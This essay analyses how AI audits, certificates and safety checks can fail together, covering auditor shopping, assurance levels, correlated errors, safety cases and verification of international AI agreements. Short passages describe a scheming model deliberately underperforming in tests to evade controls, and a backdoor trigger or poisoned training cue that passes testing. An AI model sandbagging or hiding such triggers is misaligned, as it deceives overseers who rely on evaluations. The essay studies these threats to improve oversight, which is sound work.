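Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would decide which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators. Each AI company would have to hire one. Because the regulators compete, they would have a reason to invent better and cheaper checks, which legislators lack the expertise and speed to develop. A regulator whose clients fail to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has argued for a voluntary version, in which companies that pass get some protection from lawsuits. He hopes it would "insulate the facts" about safety from politics.

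The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks that such a market would reward leniency. His main precedent is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and went to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. The agencies also had government approval. A strict agency would lose business at once, while any penalty for leniency would be small and years away. He adds that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

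Simple arithmetic supports him on shopping around. Suppose an auditor rejects an unsafe system 80% of the time. If the developer can try only one auditor, it has a 20% chance of passing. If it can quietly try five whose judgments are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

Each auditor is honest and fairly good, yet a certificate from one of them means little unless the reader knows how many others refused.

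Scholl considers assigning auditors at random, which would stop this, but objects that it would also end the competition meant to produce better methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment and central payment can work very well, but there a second team could remeasure a chimney and find out whether the first had lied. AI safety often has no agreed instrument, so it needs new methods more and Scholl's objection is stronger. A government could fund research on methods separately and pay randomly assigned auditors to apply them.

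A deeper problem with Hadfield and Clark's scheme is that it relies on the government to discipline regulators based on outcomes. This could work for frequent harms, such as wrongful refusals of credit, because a bad regulator's clients would soon have a worse record, but not for a catastrophe that may happen only once, because the government would learn which regulator's licence to withdraw only after it happened. Freedman's version adds a reward for passing an audit, which makes lenient auditors more attractive.

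California's legislators seem to have moved away from that reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to have an audit at all. Scholl claims that a market of auditors could never put safety first. His examples don't support a claim that broad, but it is well supported as a prediction about auditors whom the developer chooses, pays and can replace.

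### Deeper access and graded assurance

Financial auditors give a full opinion only on annual accounts. They review quarterly accounts, mostly by asking questions and comparing figures, and word their reports differently, so an investor who knows the wording can tell how much checking took place. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the state bills, mistakenly writes that audits assure markets that the quarterly accounts of Apple and IBM are true.

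*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes something similar for AI. Miles Brundage, whose 2020 report recommended third-party audits, founded the institute. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The scale would help buyers, because "independently audited" currently covers everything from a week of interviews to months of testing. Buyers would still need to ask what claim the auditor checked, because even a very thorough audit can be based on a badly chosen framework.

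An earlier version of SB 813 also had two grades, neither of which is in the final law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one set of standards would have covered minimum legal compliance and another would have recognised systems that substantially exceeded it.

Higher levels of assurance require more access. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats the ability to send inputs to a model and observe the outputs as the minimum. Auditors with access to the weights can also, for example, retrain the model slightly to find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards, which querying alone would not reveal. Access to training data and internal documents helps them check other claims. He argues that the level of access should match the claim being checked, since each extra level brings risks to security, privacy and trade secrets.

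In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators a place inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Krywko collected the objections to this arrangement. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo thinks auditors need to talk to staff more than they need documents, but warns that people who share an office and go for drinks together find it hard to criticise one another.

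Rotating the evaluators every few months would reduce the risk of capture, but it would also remove people who have just learned how the company works. Banking supervisors face the same trade-off with the examiners they station inside large banks. Redaction seems easier to deal with. AB 1405 requires auditors to list gaps in their access, and an embedded evaluator could likewise publish how many passages the company removed and what they were about.

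### What certification achieves

Outside checks can make companies behave better. California's workplace safety agency chooses some firms for inspection at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson could compare them with similar firms it had not chosen. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, they found that injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors worked for the government and could impose fines, so a private certificate might achieve less. But the study is good evidence that an inspector the firm did not choose can prevent harm by checking ordinary practices, even though the inspection does not prove that the workplace is safe.

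Certification can hold AI companies to a minimum set of practices. A developer that must show an auditor its plan for securing model weights has to write one, put someone in charge of it and keep records. Some companies already do this, so certification changes little for them, but it matters more for a company that would otherwise have postponed the work until after its next release.

Audits also make information public. Under the Illinois law, a company that departs from its own framework will have to publish an auditor's explanation of each deviation, subject to redaction. Customers can ask about the deviations, and journalists can compare one year's report with the next. Publication remains largely useful even if the framework is poor, because outsiders can criticise a published threshold whether or not the company complies with it.

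Certification identifies who made a statement, which makes it easier to hold them responsible if it is false. A registered auditor in California must sign and date each report and keep the supporting documents for ten years. If a certified system injures someone, the victim's lawyers can find out what the auditor examined, what the company withheld, and who knew about the fault. Women with PIP breast implants needed those kinds of records, and the dispute over what TÜV Rheinland should have checked went through the courts for more than a decade.

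## What several checks establish together

An AI system can have accurate logs, faithful explanations, reproducible results and a valid certificate. Passing all four checks is better evidence than passing one, but how much better depends on whether the checks tend to miss the same faults. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault or dependence that makes several checks fail together.

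### Four passes in an invented case

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that recommends drug doses. The figures in this example are invented. The hospital thinks there is a 20% chance the system has a serious fault. It reviews the log, tests the explanations, reruns past cases and examines the supplier's certificate. A sound system passes each check 95% of the time, and a faulty one 30% of the time.

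Imagine 10,000 such systems, 8,000 of them sound and 2,000 faulty. Assume that the checks are independent, so that once we know whether a system is faulty, the result of one check doesn't help to predict the result of another. The numbers of sound and faulty systems that pass all four are then

$$8{,}000 \times 0.95^4 \approx 6{,}516, \qquad 2{,}000 \times 0.30^4 \approx 16.$$

About 16 of the 6,532 systems that pass all four checks have a serious fault, so passing all four lowers the probability of a serious fault from 20% to 0.25%. However, 1,484 sound systems fail at least one check.

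### Faults that every check misses

Now suppose that half of all serious faults lie in the specification or the input data. For example, the system might expect weights in kilograms while one ward records them in pounds. As with the lender that misread a monthly income, none of the four checks tests whether the recorded figure is correct. Each check therefore passes a system with this kind of fault 95% of the time, as often as it passes a sound one.

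About 8 of the 1,000 systems with ordinary faults pass all four checks, as do about 815 of the 1,000 with faults in the specification or data. So 823 of the 7,339 systems that pass, or 11.2%, are faulty.

| Checks passed | Chance of a fault if the checks are independent | Chance of a fault if every check tends to miss half of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 14.1% |
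| 2 | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 11.2% |

More checks of the same kind would hardly help. For every eight sound systems there is one with a specification or data fault, and it passes these checks as often as the sound ones do. The chance that a system has a fault therefore cannot fall below one in nine, or 11.1%, however many of these checks it passes.

The comparison is slightly unfair because each check in the second case also passes more faulty systems on average (62.5%). To isolate the effect of dependence, suppose each check still passes 30% of faulty systems overall, but passes a quarter of them 95% of the time and the rest about 8% of the time. Four passes then leave a 5.9% chance of a fault, more than twenty times the figure for independent checks. Measuring each check separately would give 30% in both cases. To find the difference, someone would have to run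 all the checks on the same faulty systems and count how many systems passed every check.

### A check against outcomes

The hospital could instead measure the drug in patients' blood and compare it with the level that the right dose should produce. Suppose this fifth check passes 95% of sound systems and 20% of faulty ones, regardless of the kind of fault or the results of the other checks. About 6,190 sound systems and 165 faulty ones would then pass all five checks, and the chance that a system passing every check is faulty would fall from 11.2% to 2.6%. A fifth check of the old kind would lower it only to 11.1%.

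The blood test is only a little better than the other checks at finding ordinary faults. It helps so much because a wrong dose produces a wrong blood level whether the fault is in the model, the specification or the recorded weight. But patients must receive the doses before their blood can be tested, so the hospital would have to start with a small, closely supervised trial.

Outcomes can also be missing for the cases that matter. The lender, for instance, could not use repayment records to identify applicants it wrongly refused, because it never lent to them.

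### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from the same specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program, which they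 had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

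About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes. They do not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. A mistake there would probably have been worse, since all 27 programmers worked from it.

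The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The conclusion is only that several versions may be more reliable than one, but less reliable than if they failed independently.

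At very low failure rates, nobody can directly test whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli make this objection to claims about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For example, if two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence predicts that they fail together once in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure.

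### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost. Language models have made this much cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again. Developers also use several models to judge another model's work. Both practices work best if the models make different mistakes.

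*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

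Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the 60% may no longer hold. The figure also measures only how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Agreement on a wrong answer is the worst case for a majority vote, because the vote then confirms the mistake. The jury of three OpenAI models that unanimously accepted a non-existent security flaw is a small example. Choosing a judge from another developer probably helps, but running the program or looking up the source should help more, because the result doesn't depend on what another model learned in training.

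### Weak links and shared suppliers

Sometimes an auditor needs every piece of evidence, not just one that works. A loan decision might pass from a company that retrieves the applicant's file to another that scores it, and then to the lender. If $V_h$ is how well an auditor can verify handoff $h$, Han argues that for the whole decision

$$V_{\text{whole}} \le \min_h V_h.$$

Good records at nine handoffs do not make up for a missing record at the tenth. If each of ten handoff records has a 99% chance of being kept, and losses are independent, the auditor has a complete set only about 90% of the time.

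Dependence helps here, unlike with the hospital's checks. If all ten records are in one storage system that works 99% of the time, the set is complete 99% of the time. But if the company keeps one record as a backup for another, a single storage failure can lose both. A shared cause of failure is most harmful when people rely on one check to catch what another misses.

Different companies can also share a common cause. In Han's model, a firm's exposure to changes in an outside AI system is

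$$e = u(1 - \theta),$$

where $u$ is how heavily it relies on the system and $\theta$ is how much control it has over replaying old versions, both of which can be read as running from 0 to 1. A bank that relies entirely on an outside model and cannot replay the old version has an exposure of 1. If it keeps a working copy, its exposure is 0. When the supplier changes the model, every exposed bank loses some ability to reproduce its past decisions at the same time.

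Han measured how common shared reliance is in 24.4 million US mortgage applications from six large states between 2019 and 2023. The applications went to 4,487 lenders, but two systems, run by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of the automated decisions each year. More than a third of the 2,376 lenders that used automated systems sent over 99% of their decisions through a single system.

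An applicant who seeks a second opinion from another lender may therefore get it from the same system. But Han notes that the data show only that lenders rely on the same systems, not that those systems failed or that lenders were unable to replay old decisions. Sharing a system also has an advantage, since one good audit or correction can benefit thousands of lenders.

### Arguments with two legs

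Safety engineers often support a claim with two different arguments, which they call legs. For example, a British defence standard suggested combining a logical proof that the software is correct with statistical testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to not putting all your eggs in one basket.

Two legs of an argument that each leave a 10% doubt about the claim do not necessarily leave 1% together. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, warn against multiplying the doubts and work out what happens when the legs depend on each other.

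Their claim is that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. For the testing leg, engineers run the system $n$ times and use an oracle, a means of deciding whether each output is right. If the oracle is correct and the system fails with probability $s$, it passes every test with probability

$$(1 - s)^n.$$

A system that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. In verification, engineers try to prove that the system meets its specification. Testing and verification are connected because a mistake in the specification makes a mistake more likely in the oracle, which is used to judge whether the system passes each test. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any system passes the tests if the oracle is wrong, and passes verification if the specification is wrong.

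In one reasonably plausible example, adding a second leg to the argument reduced the doubt to a third of what it had been with one. But the same study also found that a second leg that entirely supports the claim can sometimes lower confidence in it.

To see how this can happen, suppose that 900 of 1,000 systems have a correct specification and 100 have a wrong one. Of those with a correct specification, 90 are perfect, 630 have small faults but are safe enough to meet the claim, and 180 are unsafe. Of those with a wrong specification, 50 are safe enough and 50 are unsafe. Assume also that a wrong specification always comes with a wrong oracle, and that a correct oracle exposes every unsafe system and passes the rest.

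| | Correct specification, safe enough | Wrong specification, safe enough | Wrong specification, unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass testing | 720 | 50 | 50 | 6.1% |
| Also pass verification | 90 | 50 | 50 | 26.3% |

When the specification is correct, only perfect systems pass verification, so the 630 systems with small faults fail. All 100 systems with a wrong specification still pass. Perfect systems are rare in this example, so a successful proof is a sign that the specification may be wrong, which also casts doubt on the tests.

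The result depends heavily on the pessimistic assumption. If only 10% of systems passed verification against a wrong specification, 5 of the 100 remaining systems would be unsafe, and the second leg would reduce the doubt from 6.1% to 5%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether the paradox arises when experts judge real systems. An engineer who gets a surprisingly easy proof should still check the specification before counting it as extra support.

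### Can checks on predictions replace checks on explanations?

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, an August 2026 preprint by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, presents a mathematical argument for checking both a model's predictions and its explanations. It defines a prediction-side certificate $C$ as any measure a tester could calculate from the model's inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs on a set of test conditions $P$. Examples include accuracy and how well the model's confidence matches its success rate. Such a certificate doesn't have to come from an outside body.

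Their explanation measure uses a profile of how strongly the model's output responds to each input. The measure, $F$, is 1 if the profile matches a reference profile and lower if it differs. The theorem states that for any gap $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and any loss of accuracy $\gamma$ below one half, there are two models $f$ and $f'$, test conditions $P$ and conditions of use $P'$ for which

$$C(f) = C(f') \text{ for every } C, \qquad F(f) = 1, \quad F(f') \le 1 - \beta,$$

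and $f'$ is less accurate than $f$ by at least $\gamma$ under $P'$.

The proof adds an input that is always zero during testing. The sound model ignores it, while the compromised model multiplies it by a large weight. Since any weight times zero is zero, the two models give identical outputs in every test. In use, the input is sometimes 1, and the large weight then changes the answer. In a demonstration with a weight of 8, both models gave the same test results, but $F$ fell from 1 to below 0.19 and accuracy in use fell from 82% to 41%.

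The proof is sound and is another case of the two-worlds test. In practice, it proves less than the title suggests, because it assumes that testers use only inputs from $P$. A tester who set the extra input to 1 would see the difference without looking inside the model. Shakhovska and colleagues state this restriction, but their conclusion that detecting the fault requires access to the model's structure is true only under it. The argument is stronger when the extra input is a secret phrase, since a tester is unlikely to guess it.

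Fidelity in this sense also differs from faithfulness. A perfectly faithful account of the compromised model would report the large weight and therefore score badly. Someone must also supply a trustworthy reference profile. If an attacker had already tampered with the model used to make that profile, the tampered model would score 1.

Shakhovska and colleagues describe the two kinds of check as unable to replace each other, but the theorem covers only one direction. The other direction is easy to show for their measure. The profile depends on the model and its inputs but not on the right answers, so a model can have the same profile in two hospitals and be accurate in only one. Their experiments also support this. They trained a classifier on messages from January 2026 to predict which ones people would forward widely. The sets of answers it gave contained the right one 93% of the time in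 January but only 82% by May, while its explanation profile barely changed.

The paper's attack experiments give less support for relying on explanation checks. A rare cue planted in the training messages let an attacker get 88% of chosen messages misread as popular. Validation accuracy rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made the task easier. The explanation profile drifted from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger, but it stayed below the paper's limit of 0.20, so the model would still have passed. With a small language model, the explanation check missed the planted phrase completely because the test messages did not contain it. Two kinds of check can therefore miss the same problem if testers apply them to the same inputs.

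### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe good practice as breaking the overall claim down by hazard, explaining what would count as dealing with each hazard adequately, and then identifying the evidence. Since the evidence and the argument are usually imperfect, a useful safety case also records the reasons for doubt.

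For the hospital's dosing system, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system used the weight on the patient's record | Log | Nobody checked the unit |
| The dose changes correctly with weight | Reruns with different weights | The test assumes kilograms |
| Another team gets the same doses | Independent rerun | The team used the same records |
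| The supplier controls the quality of its data | Certificate | The auditor did not visit the wards |

Each doubt might look minor in a separate report, but listing them together shows that nobody has checked the recorded weights against the patients' actual weights. The hospital could weigh a sample of patients before paying for another audit.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim with such gaps "fragile". The term applies if an independent party cannot check the claim under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support it. A fragile claim may still be true, so the hospital can use the term to identify which part of the case needs work without accusing the supplier of lying.

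### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet less than two years before the accident. It was meant to find hazards of this kind, but it did not show how serious this one was. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading BAE's reports, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had not supervised it properly.

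Three organisations had therefore accepted the case, but they did not provide three independent checks. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork to finish. He recommended shorter documents, which he wanted to call "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove safety.

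The Nimrod case also shows that recording doubts is not enough. The open hazards were on record, but nobody with the power to ground or modify the aircraft acted on them. A safety case for an AI system should name the person who must resolve each doubt and state what happens if they can't. For the dosing system, a named pharmacist might have to confirm the units on every ward before the system is used.

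*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* considers arguments that a model cannot scheme against its developers, that it could not cause serious harm if it did, or that other controls would stop it. A model that deliberately performs badly in tests could weaken all three arguments at once, because developers would underestimate its ability to scheme, to cause harm and to get past the controls. Adding more behavioural tests would not solve this problem if the model could recognise those too.

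### Designing checks to fail separately

Engineers can also choose checks that depend on different things. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers deliberately look for ways that several parts could fail together, and change the design to remove them or make them less likely.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply similar thinking to agreements between countries. Suppose two rivals agree that nobody may release a very powerful model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each country would need to confirm that the other had reported its large-scale computing truthfully, and that it had no hidden data centres. The proposal covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for months and has six layers:

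| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of what they run | The supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Outside devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other measurements show whether the declared work adds up | Parts of the analysis are still unsolved |
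| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own information | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and expect that each, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Combining them is sensible because a failure in one need not disable the others. If a chip is faulty, an engineer can still report a secret project, and engineers who keep quiet out of loyalty do not change a data centre's power consumption.

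Some of the layers still share weaknesses. The network taps and the sensors both rely on trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so a country that corrupted those computers might defeat both. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer misses half of all violations. Six independent layers would together miss about 1.6% of them. If the two layers in each of those pairs always failed together, the six would be equivalent to four independent layers and would miss 6.25%, which is still far less than the 50% a single layer would miss.

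The technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. All six layers would check only whether countries had obeyed the rule, since the paper treats choosing effective rules as a separate problem.

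Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teams, groups that try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Some teams should try to hide one training run from all six layers. Testing each layer separately would show how often it fails, but not how often all six miss the same violation.
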